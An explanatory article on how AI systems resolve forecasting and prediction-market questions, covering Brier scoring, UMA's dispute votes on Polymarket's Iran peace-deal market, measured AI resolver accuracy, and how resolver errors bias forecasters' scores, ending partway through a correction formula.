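# Scoring forecasts when an AI system decides what happened

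## What does it mean for an AI to resolve a forecasting question?

A forecasting question is about whether an event will happen by a given date, and forecasters answer it with a probability. After that date, someone has to decide what happened before the forecasts can be judged. This is called resolving the question, and the resolver can be a person, a group or, increasingly, an AI system. An AI resolver is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads the question, searches for evidence and returns an answer.

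The website Metaculus asks its users for probabilities on forecasting questions and ranks the users by accuracy. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who buys a contract at 80 cents profits on average only if the event's chance is above 80%, so people read the price as a probability. Researchers also ask AI models many such questions to see how well the models predict events.

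### From question to score

In 2026 Polymarket's traders could bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, including 15 June. A title like that leaves most of the details to the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as YES or NO and which sources the resolver may use. According to the copy of the contract in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, an agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or used equivalent language. The rules excluded explicitly temporary agreements, giving the example of an extension of the two-week ceasefire announced that April.

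People can submit forecasts until the question closes. The resolver then either records an answer, YES or NO, or annuls the question, in which case nobody receives a score for it. The recorded answer usually matches the true answer, the one that a correct reading of the criteria and the facts would give, but the two can differ.

Suppose a forecaster said 0.8 and the resolver recorded YES. A common way to grade this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES as 1 and NO as 0:

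Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecaster gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better. With a recorded NO, the same forecast would have scored 0.64, and someone who says 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors add up the squares for both outcomes and flip the sign so that higher is better. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, do this, and on their version the 0.8 comes out at −0.08.)

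The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, which gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports r, their expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on r. The first is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting p. Gu and colleagues define a proper scoring rule as one on which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and a strictly proper rule as one on which every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1.

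A single score is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who correctly puts an event's chance at 0.8 will still score 0.64 one time in five, when the event doesn't happen. It is more useful to know whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the events they put at 80% happen. Checking this takes many questions. On 25 independent questions, each with a true chance of 80%, the share that resolve YES will typically differ from 80% by about 8 percentage points, so it would be easy to miss that a forecaster's 80% should have been 70%. With 400 questions, the typical error falls to 2 points. Difficulty also matters. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that getting 85% of questions right means nothing unless you know how hard they were, which is why serious comparisons measure forecasters against each other.

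### How people resolve questions

On Metaculus, staff read the criteria, look up what happened and enter the answer. Kalshi also settles its own markets, under a predefined rulebook overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*).

Polymarket has outsiders resolve most of its markets through UMA, a blockchain protocol whose participants settle claims about the world by staking money on them. Under Polymarket's documented procedure, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone may dispute the proposal within the next two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If someone disputes it, a second round begins with a new proposal. If someone disputes that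 one too, holders of UMA's crypto token vote on the answer after a day or two of debate. A contested market can take four to six days to resolve.

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit proposals to approved addresses, so the documentation's statement that anyone can propose no longer holds for every market. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. A comparison of two months is weak evidence, but both changes are in the expected direction. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says that an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95% to be approved. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

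Voters submit their votes in secret over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked, or locked up in order to vote. An answer needs 65% of all staked tokens to win; otherwise, the question goes to another round. UMA's *FAQs* define the correct answer as the one on which the majority agreed. Voters who back a losing answer or fail to vote lose 0.1% of their stake to those who backed the winning one. The hope is that voters who cannot see each other's votes will converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer to coordinate on.

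In the post *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel and Horst Eidenmüller, a fellow legal scholar at Oxford, object that this pays people to predict what the majority will say, whereas an arbitrator has to work out the right answer. They grant that guessing may produce the correct result. On an easy question it nearly always should, because everyone can see the answer and knows that everyone else can too. The objection matters for hard questions, and Polymarket soon had a very large one.

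### The Iran dispute

On 14 June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the memorandum declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

Traders who had bought YES could say that the first provision matched the criteria almost word for word. They also had statements from both governments. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that Donald Trump wrote that the deal was complete, and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council then confirmed that the two sides had finalized the memorandum. Traders on the other side replied that an agreement to reach a final agreement is an interim one, and that Iran's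 nuclear program and the sanctions were still up for negotiation.

They also objected to the date. According to Ynet, the rules required an official signing, or public announcements by both governments that they had signed, and Trump didn't sign until 17 June, two days after the deadline. That day he told reporters that the document was a memorandum of understanding and that the United States would resume shooting if he didn't like it.

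The Block found that by the morning of 17 June, with voting still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to YES. The final result was YES, and Polymarket paid out accordingly. Trading across all the deadlines came to about $479 million, including $177 million on 15 June. A group of losing traders complained to Polymarket, got no response and threatened to go to court.

One of them, Omer Aganihu, counted 565 voters and calculated that the seven largest holders cast 50.3% of the votes, all for YES. At least three crypto wallets with bets on YES also appeared to have voted YES, which UMA cannot prevent. Aganihu concludes that seven people effectively decided the matter, but this overstates their power. Half the votes falls short of the 65% threshold, so the seven could have blocked any other answer but could not have imposed their own. If the 99% figure held to the end, nearly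 all the remaining voting power also went to YES. Still, the near-unanimous vote doesn't prove that hundreds of people read the memorandum and each judged it permanent, because anyone who expected YES to win had a financial reason to vote for it.

Careful people with the same documents could disagree about whether YES was the true answer. Ynet treats continued attacks as a clear sign that no final agreement existed, but the later fighting does not settle the question. The criteria were about the agreement's wording, and parties can declare a permanent peace that fails within a month. YES seems at least defensible on permanence. The case for it looks weaker on the date, if the rules did require a signing or two announcements of one.

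Better drafting would have helped only partly. The people who wrote the criteria explicitly excluded a temporary ceasefire but did not foresee a document that was permanent in one clause and provisional in another. Polymarket can publish clarifications after trading begins, but its rules forbid any that change the question's fundamental intent, and the traders disagreed about what that intent was.

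### Resolving is a different task from forecasting

Trading continued during the dispute, and Chepkova observes that users could in effect bet on how the voters resolving the question would rule.

Forecasting and resolving are easy to confuse, especially when the same language model can do both. A forecaster puts a probability on something still open, while a resolver determines afterward what happened, when, and whether it meets the rules. A forecaster who says 0.8 may have done nothing wrong if the answer turns out to be NO, but a resolver who enters NO when the true answer is YES has made a mistake. UMA has a special voting option for proposals that come too early. Its example is someone who names the Eagles as winners of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ends, and who is therefore forecasting even if the Eagles go on to win.

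Some forecasting questions are easier to resolve than others. Polymarket runs markets on whether the price of bitcoin will rise or fall over a set period, and it resolves these without UMA. A data feed supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and a program compares them. Most facts are harder to check. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a market, with more than $115 million in bets, on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Payouts stalled while traders argued over the timeline of the attack. Another market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. Some traders maintained that it had, and that a regulatory filing revealed the sale only after the deadline. UMA's voters settled on NO. Both disputes were about plain facts, but traders lacked timely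 evidence of them.

Other questions are matters of interpretation, where people agree on what happened but disagree about whether it counts. The Iran memorandum is one example. Another is Cardi B's appearance at the 2026 Super Bowl, where the rapper danced onstage and traders debated whether this was a "performance". Polymarket decided that it was. Kalshi, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), declined to decide and essentially gave refunds, which is close to an annulment. UMA uses the word "intersubjective" for claims that lie between hard fact and personal opinion but that informed observers can still agree on. The Iran vote was a much harder test of this idea than UMA's own examples, such as election outcomes and sports results, which are mostly plain facts.

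A resolver can also enter YES or NO when no one can check whether the entry is right. Astral Codex Ten had an AI forecaster estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and gave as one reason that the country does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. Questions about causes, such as whether a policy would bring about some result, are even harder to check because no later observation reveals what would have happened without the policy.

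### Why the task is passing to AI

Staff and token holders can keep up when there are few questions and the forecasters are people, but AI forecasters have increased the number of questions. Astral Codex Ten judged that by the summer of 2026 the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, and an AI trader can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Anyone who wants to train or compare such systems needs scores on thousands of questions, soon enough to act on them. If a careful person takes fifteen minutes to resolve a question, ten thousand questions take 2,500 hours, more than a working year, whereas a language model can work on many of them at once.

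Prediction markets have also been moving toward automated resolution. UMA lets bots propose answers, dispute them and vote, and by mid-2025 its blog was describing UMA's own AI tool, the Optimistic Truth Bot.

The Brier score takes the resolver's answer as a 1 or a 0, with no allowance for doubt about what happened. A forecaster who gave the Iran deal a probability of 0.8 scored 0.04 because the question resolved yes. If the voters had put more weight on the 60-day clause and resolved it no on the same evidence, that forecast would have scored 0.64, where lower is better. Resolving questions faster doesn't fix this problem, and an AI resolver that misreads one kind of clause can repeat the mistake across thousands of questions before anyone checks.

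## How accurate are AI resolvers?

A resolver's error rate is the share of questions on which the recorded answer differs from the true answer. To measure it, someone has to find the true answers by carefully resolving the same questions again. An AI resolver is supposed to save that work, so testers usually pick questions that a platform such as Polymarket has already settled and count how often the AI gives the same answer. This measures agreement with the platform, which can be higher or lower than accuracy because platforms make mistakes too.

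### Four errors in a hundred

The most informative test comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI agents for research and forecasting. These agents are language models that can run searches and open web pages on their own. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents write 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. The questions included whether the US Food and Drug Administration would approve a particular treatment for dry eye and whether the Toronto Maple Leafs would lead their division on New Year's Eve.

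Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question separately, one of them with a different prompt from the other two. If all three agreed, their answer became the recorded answer. If they didn't, which happened on about one question in eleven, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

The prompt required the agents to read the criteria very literally and to look for the source named there instead of stopping at a search snippet. To make mistakes easy for a person to spot, each agent also had to write an argument strong enough to convince someone who had just lost money on the question, list its searches and links, and point out its weakest steps.

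Of 1,499 questions, the agents resolved 436 as YES and 1,058 as NO, and annulled 5. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 and disagreed with the agents on 4. One YES should have been a NO, one NO should have been a YES, and the agents had answered two questions they should have annulled. The agents got 95 of the 97 questions that the expert resolved as YES or NO right.

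Four errors in a sample of 100 are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Bosse and colleagues start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the sample. This gives an estimate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, that would mean about 73 wrong resolutions, with a plausible range of 24 to 147.

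The expert's answers could also be wrong. Only one person resolved the sample, and a single mistake would move the estimate by about a percentage point. As a baseline, a program that always answered NO would have been right about 71% of the time, because that share of the recorded answers was NO.

### What the agents got wrong

Bosse and colleagues report that agents sometimes failed because they struggled to retrieve information behind a form or search box, data that loads only after a click, and exact figures in long PDFs. They saw the same limits in every AI research tool they had used except OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser much as a person does, so better tools may remove this obstacle. Agents could usually work around these limits because most facts appear in several places, although they sometimes misread a secondary source.

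Establishing that something obscure had not happened was harder. One question was whether the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organizations to its main sanctions list under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December. To answer this properly, a resolver has to count the qualifying additions in the sanctions database. The Gemini agents got it wrong, apparently because they found no search results reporting the additions and took that to mean there were none.

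A resolver that finds no report of an event can safely enter NO if the event would have been widely reported, as a US attack on Greenland would have been. Suppose an event is as likely as not to have happened. If a search would find a report of it 99% of the time when it had happened, finding nothing lowers the probability that it happened to about 1%. If a search would find a report only 30% of the time, the probability is still about 41%. Many bureaucratic events are of this second kind. Another of the hard questions was whether the EU or Italy would formalize financing or publish a tender for the East African extension of Blue-Raman, a project few newspapers would follow that closely.

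The choice of model also mattered. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety program on its website between mid-October and the end of December. By the time the models resolved it, the live page could no longer show what had been there in those weeks. Opus 4.5 either recognized this or checked copies from those weeks on the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages. Gemini 3 Pro based its answer on the current page's "last updated" date, which fell inside the window, even though an agency can update a page without adding an award.

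Gemini 3 Pro also tended not to annul questions. The expert annulled 3 of the 100 questions, one because a government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected and two because the permitted sources did not publish the required figures. An agent that enters YES or NO on such a question must have relied on something the criteria don't allow. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 58 of all their questions (3.9%) needed annulling. The agents annulled 5, all based on Opus 4.5's output. Even at the lower end of the estimate's 95% interval, 1.1%, about 16 questions would have needed annulling.

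Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the model, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Their prompt may have contributed. They told the model to resolve the question YES or NO and brought up annulment only later, as something to mention among the weaknesses of its answer. A resolver that could choose "annul" as a third answer might annul more often, and this would be easy to test.

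### The filter before the test

The 95% success rate for AI resolvers was measured on questions that other AI agents had selected, so it may not hold for other questions. AI agents first wrote 14,073 questions. Bosse and colleagues then had further agents rate each one for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could resolve it. They kept only the questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, or about 11%.

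On the last of these checks, the agent was to give the top rating, "very certainly yes", only if it put the chance of a successful resolution above 95%. It had to try to open the source named in the criteria and report the current value. If it couldn't, it was to assume that a later agent would probably fail too. Part of the ambiguity check was whether ten people looking at the same source would broadly agree on the outcome. Together, these checks should have removed many of the questions that resolvers get wrong.

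Discarding questions this way is sensible when building a test for forecasters, because the builder can drop nine out of ten candidates and still have plenty. Someone who needs to know about one particular sanctions decision can't discard that question. The error rate was probably higher on the discarded questions, but nobody knows by how much, because the agents resolved only the questions that were kept.

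The filter also let through some bad questions, including the OFAC question. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and judged 12 (8%) to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* puts the share of questions that Metaculus annuls at roughly 8%, about twice the estimate for the filtered set. The questions were therefore fairly clean by the standards of the field, which is one more reason to expect a resolver to do worse elsewhere.

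### Agreement on disputed markets

Markets whose resolution somebody has already challenged are at the other extreme, and they are rare. According to *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026), traders formally disputed 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, about one in 320. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected the disputed markets on Polymarket as of October 2025 and kept the 259 that had since reached a final resolution. They gave each market to five language models with web search and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

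| Model | Agreed with the final resolution (of 259) | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.0%) | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.4%) | 86.1% |

The top three models are four markets apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-4o are clearly behind. Running a model several times does not seem to help much. Claude's answer differed from the final resolution on 31 markets but varied between runs on only 11, so on at least 20 of those 31 it gave the same answer in all three runs.

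Not all the disputed markets were difficult, so 90% agreement on them is not necessarily more impressive than 95% accuracy on filtered questions. Many disputes are only about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", UMA's verdict on a premature proposal. Such a market can be easy to resolve once the event is over.

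Some of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote, because UMA's token holders normally vote only after a second dispute. Wen and colleagues included any market with at least one dispute, and they describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. In such a case, the model agreed with a second proposal that nobody had challenged.

The models may also have seen the answer. A model that finds a news story about how a disputed market ended can match UMA's decision without judging the dispute itself. Wen and colleagues asked the models to ignore anything published after the decision, but a request in a prompt is a weak safeguard. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, faced the same problem when they tested forecasters on past events. They set a search engine to return only pages from before a certain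 date, but still withheld 16% of the pages after another AI checked each one.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models can predict which markets will be disputed. They gave four models only the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about filters that judge a question by its wording. It doesn't show that the FutureSearch filter failed, because those agents could look up the sources, and a well-written question can still be disputed.

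### When the platform's answer is in doubt

In the summer of 2025, traders put more than $200 million into a Polymarket market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that there was no tie. People proposed YES and NO, others disputed both, and UMA's voters settled on NO. Wen and colleagues describe the backlash from traders, who complained of centralized control and subjective interpretation. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

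Comparing an AI's answer with UMA's NO would reveal little about how well the AI reads evidence, because everyone could see the photographs. Liu and colleagues use this market as an example of an ambiguous one, where there may be no single correct answer and voters are partly deciding what the question meant. An AI could still be useful there by applying the same reading every time or by reporting that the rules don't settle the matter, but agreement with the vote doesn't test either ability.

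UMA's voters have also been wrong about plainer facts. A March 2025 market, with about $7 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, but someone proposed YES and, after a challenge, voters confirmed it. An AI that correctly answered NO would have been marked wrong if it were scored against UMA's result. UMA has no independent check on whether a vote was right.

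How far can this distort a test? Let e be the platform's error rate, and let s be the share of its errors that the AI repeats. On yes-or-no questions that have a true answer,

accuracy = agreement + e(1 − 2s)

An AI's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with the platform only because of questions the platform got wrong, where the AI is right if it disagrees with the platform. If the platform's error rate is e, the AI's accuracy is higher than its agreement by e when it repeats none of the platform's errors, and lower by e when it repeats all of them. For example, if 5% of the final resolutions in the sample of 259 were wrong, DeepSeek's agreement of 89.6% would fit any accuracy from 84.6% to 94.6%.

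On ordinary markets e is probably small, so agreement is a good proxy for accuracy, but it is a poor one on disputed markets, where people most want help from an AI. Wen and colleagues hope that language models could reduce bias and manipulation in UMA's votes. High agreement with those votes can't show that they would, because a model that matched every vote would also match the manipulated ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) scored models against Kalshi's own rulings, so its results call for similar caution.

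### Figures from the makers

Companies that sell or run resolution services have published their own results. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports a test for Chainlink, which supplies blockchains with outside data such as prices. In the test, GPT-4o resolved 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected the full text of relevant web pages, and had the model work out the answer from them. Its answers matched Polymarket's on 89.3% of the outcomes.

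How often the system agreed with Polymarket depended heavily on the subject. It matched 99.7% of outcomes in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics, so it disagreed about fifty times as often on politics as on sports. An overall agreement rate therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. The same system would score about 98% with nine sports questions for every political one, and about 92% with equal numbers of each.

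Sports results are easy to resolve because an official source publishes them soon after the game. Vass and colleagues found that the system had trouble with counting and the order of events. Their examples include whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and whether an interest rate rise came before or after a GDP report. Journalists seldom report such details, so the resolver has to assemble the answer itself. Rewriting the questions with clear dates helped.

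UMA's own Optimistic Truth Bot is harder to judge. UMA (2025) advertised an accuracy of "upwards of 90%" on real markets when it announced the bot in June of that year. By then the bot had handled more than 3,000 markets and was right on about 78% of them, taking UMA's outcome as correct. Leaving out answers of "50-50" and "too early" raised this to 95%. Accuracy was 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where the bot can write a short program to fetch the result from a data service. On markets about how often someone would say a certain word, which require finding a recording and a decent transcript, accuracy was 72% even without the "too early" cases.

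Most of the rise from 78% to 95% must come from markets where the bot declined to say YES or NO although a human proposer already had. Very few markets actually end in "50-50" or "too early", so leaving those out could not raise the figure by 17 points. UMA reports that people accept 98.2% of proposals without a dispute, and *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* found that only 0.4% of Polymarket markets ended in anything other than a clear YES or NO. For the 78% and 95% figures to be consistent, at least about 18% of the markets must have had an answer other than YES or NO.

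UMA says that it designed the bot to be cautious. This does little harm for UMA's purposes, because the bot can wait five minutes and try again. But a researcher who resolves a batch of questions only once would have to count any that the bot left unresolved as missing. That researcher would need to know both that the bot was right 95% of the time when it gave an answer and that it left a large share of the questions unresolved.

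The bot also had help from the traders. As UMA (2025) explained in July, a component called the Overseer checks each answer against Polymarket's live price. If the price gives the opposite outcome a probability of 85% or more, the Overseer rejects the answer and sends the question back for another attempt. The bot also started work only after a person had proposed an answer, which suggested that the evidence was already available. These safeguards are reasonable in a live market, but they mean that the 95% is not the accuracy of an AI working from the evidence alone. Researchers whose questions have no market price can't count on the same accuracy.

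UMA compares the bot with its human proposers, 98.2% of whose claims go undisputed. This is not an accuracy rate either, since an undisputed claim is one that nobody posted a bond to challenge. The comparison with UMA's earlier bot is more informative. According to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025), a prototype from about a year before reached only about 60%, mainly because it could not reliably find up-to-date information.

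### Resolution in late 2026

All these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models should do better, particularly at finding and reading sources. Researchers now routinely rely on AI to establish outcomes in other work. Two examples from October 2026 show how they limit errors, though neither includes an error rate like FutureSearch's.

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, used an AI agent to find exactly when 256 geopolitical events on Polymarket had become public. For each event, the agent searched the web twice for the earliest report that met the market's rules. If the two searches disagreed, a third decided between them. The researchers also checked by hand the times for the first 200 events searched. They then dropped the events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, which left 208.

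With a date for each event, the researchers could resolve every market about that event. If a strike happened on 28 February, for example, a market with a deadline the week before resolves NO and one with a deadline in March resolves YES. These answers matched Polymarket's on 98% of the markets. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already removed doubtful events, including some whose dates conflicted with the market. The agent also knew that every event had happened, because the researchers started from markets that had resolved YES. It never had to show that something obscure had not happened, which was the hardest task for the Gemini agents.

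Wang and colleagues built FABench, a test for AI forecasters with 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. A typical question was whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would be above 0.6%. Answers to the agents' questions must come from the official source named in the rules. Each entry records the web address, a quotation and the reasoning that leads to the answer, and the procedure calls for reading every numerical result twice. For the Polymarket questions, Wang and colleagues used the market's resolution.

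Anyone can use the records to check an entry in a minute or two. A second reading should catch a number copied from the wrong row, but it will miss a misunderstanding of the rules that is repeated in both readings. Much of the protection against errors comes from asking about company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics, which have known publication dates and fixed definitions. Wang and colleagues also dropped any question whose outcome they could not establish. Of 292 candidate questions written by agents, they discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. They do not report how many of the remaining answers a careful person would overturn.

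## How do a resolver's errors change forecasters' scores?

Suppose a resolver records the wrong answer on 5% of questions, close to the error rate that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their agents. Even if these errors are random, they can hurt some forecasters more than others and reverse their ranking. "Random" means that, among questions with the same true answer, the resolver errs no more often when a forecast is high than when it is low. This assumption fails when a forecaster and the resolver make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem.

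### Scores follow the recorded answer

Let q be the true probability of an event and e the resolver's error rate, the same for YES and NO. The resolver records YES either because the event happened and it judged correctly, with probability q(1 − e), or because the event didn't happen and it judged wrongly, with probability (1 − q)e. Together:

probability of a recorded YES = q(1 − 2e) + e

The Brier score compares a forecast with the recorded answer, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the recorded answer is yes, rather than q, the probability that the event happened. The same is true of any other strictly proper scoring rule. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) makes the general point that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts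 of the truth.

With e = 0.05, the best report for an event with a 99% chance is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.941. Someone who says 0.94 therefore beats someone who correctly says 0.99:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score, true answers | Expected Brier score, recorded answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0579 |
| 0.94 | 0.0124 | 0.0555 |

If a resolver gets 5% of questions wrong, a forecaster who is always certain and always right will average 0.05 instead of 0, because the forecaster scores 1 on each question the resolver gets wrong.

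A resolver's random errors don't cancel out, because it can only mistake a YES for a NO. A thermometer's errors might, because it can read too high or too low. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) shows that squared-error scores preserve the expected gap between two forecasters if the measured outcome is right on average, given what was known beforehand. For the 99% event, the recorded outcome averages 0.941 rather than 0.99, so the condition fails. If the error rates for YES and NO are equal, it holds only for events with a 50% chance.

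The expected score for a forecast r splits into two parts:

expected recorded score = (1 − 2e) × expected true score + e × [r² + (1 − r)²]

With e = 0.05, the first part shrinks every gap between forecasters by 10%. The second part depends only on the forecast. It adds 0.05 to the score for a forecast of 0 or 1 and 0.025 for a forecast of 0.5, so it penalizes confidence even when the confidence is justified. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the same tendency for forecasts of quantities, where noise in the outcomes generally makes scoring rules favor more spread-out forecasts.

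The formula also limits how much harm random errors can do. Bosse and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.155 for the smaller GPT-5 Mini. If random 5% errors had reversed their true order, GPT-5 would have to be much less confident than GPT-5 Mini, with an average r² + (1 − r)² more than 0.12 lower. A gap of 0.12 is slightly smaller than the gap between always forecasting 0.8 or 0.2 and always forecasting 0.9 or 0.1. That seems unlikely for two related models working from the same research. Random errors are more of a concern when several forecasters are very good and many of the questions are nearly certain.

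A resolver's errors also make it hard to compare scores over time. Take a calibrated forecaster whose true Brier score is 0.10. Their measured score would be about 0.130 with a resolver that has a 5% error rate, and about 0.106 with one that has a 1% error rate. If a tournament switched to the better resolver between seasons, the forecaster's score would improve by 0.024 even if their forecasts got no better. For comparison, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.015 in the FutureSearch test.

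Errors distort calibration too. If a forecaster's 99% events really happen 99% of the time, the resolver records YES for only 94.1% of them, and the forecaster looks overconfident. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, found that adjusting a model's probabilities to fit error-prone labels can make its true calibration worse. A developer who trains a forecaster on recorded answers runs the same risk, because the training rewards it for forecasting 94% when the correct forecast is 99%.

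### When one kind of error is more common

A resolver that records NO when it finds no news reports will miss obscure events more often than it records events that didn't happen. Suppose it records YES for 1% of questions whose true answer is NO, and NO for 10% of those whose true answer is YES. If a forecaster thinks the true answer is YES with probability q, their best report is then 0.9q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.89q.

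| True probability | Best report, 5% errors both ways | Best report, 1% false YES and 10% false NO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.811 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.891 |

Equal errors would pull the best report toward 0.5, but these unequal errors pull it toward about 0.09, which gives an advantage to forecasters who habitually underestimate the chance of obscure events.

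Which kind of error does more harm depends on how common the event is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied this for medical AI. They simulated 10,000 patients, with a language model's reading of the radiology reports as the answer key for testing a diagnostic model. Suppose 10% of the patients have the disease, and the language model catches all 1,000 of them but also wrongly labels 10% of the healthy patients as ill. The answer key then contains 1,000 real cases and 900 false ones. A perfect diagnostic model would flag only the real ones, so it would appear to detect just 53% of cases. (The paper's abstract pairs the 53% with a false-positive rate of 5%, but that would give 69%.)

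When forecasting questions are about rare events, even a low rate of false YES resolutions can change scores substantially. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 questions should resolve YES, and the resolver gets all of those right but records a false YES on 1% of the other 980. About a third of the recorded YES answers would then be wrong. A forecaster who gave every question a 1% probability would have a true Brier score of about 0.020 but a recorded score of about 0.029, which is about 50% higher.

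### Correcting the score

If the error rate is known, there is a way to undo the bias. Let S(p, answer) be any proper score for a forecast p. Replace it with

corrected score = [(1 − e) · S(p, recorded) − e · S(p, opposite)] / (1 − 2e)

where "opposite" is the answer the resolver didn't record. To see that this works, write A for the score the forecast would get on the true answer and B for its score on the wrong one. The resolver is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the expected corrected score is

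{(1 − e)[(1 − e)A − eB] + e[(1 − e)B − eA]} / (1 − 2e)
= [(1 − e)² − e²]A / (1 − 2e) = A

The B terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, so on average forecasters get the scores a perfect resolver would have given them.

Individual corrected Brier scores can fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1. With e = 0.05, a forecast of 0.99 gets −0.054 if the resolver records YES and 1.035 if it records NO. The correction is equivalent to counting a recorded YES as 1.056 and a recorded NO as −0.056, squaring the difference from the forecast, and subtracting a constant. Moving the two outcomes apart offsets the pull toward 0.5 that the resolver's errors create.

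This is a special case of a formula given by Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, which allows the two error rates to differ. If a is the rate of false YES answers and b the rate of false NO answers, the corrected scores are

recorded YES: [(1 − a) · S(p, YES) − b · S(p, NO)] / (1 − a − b)
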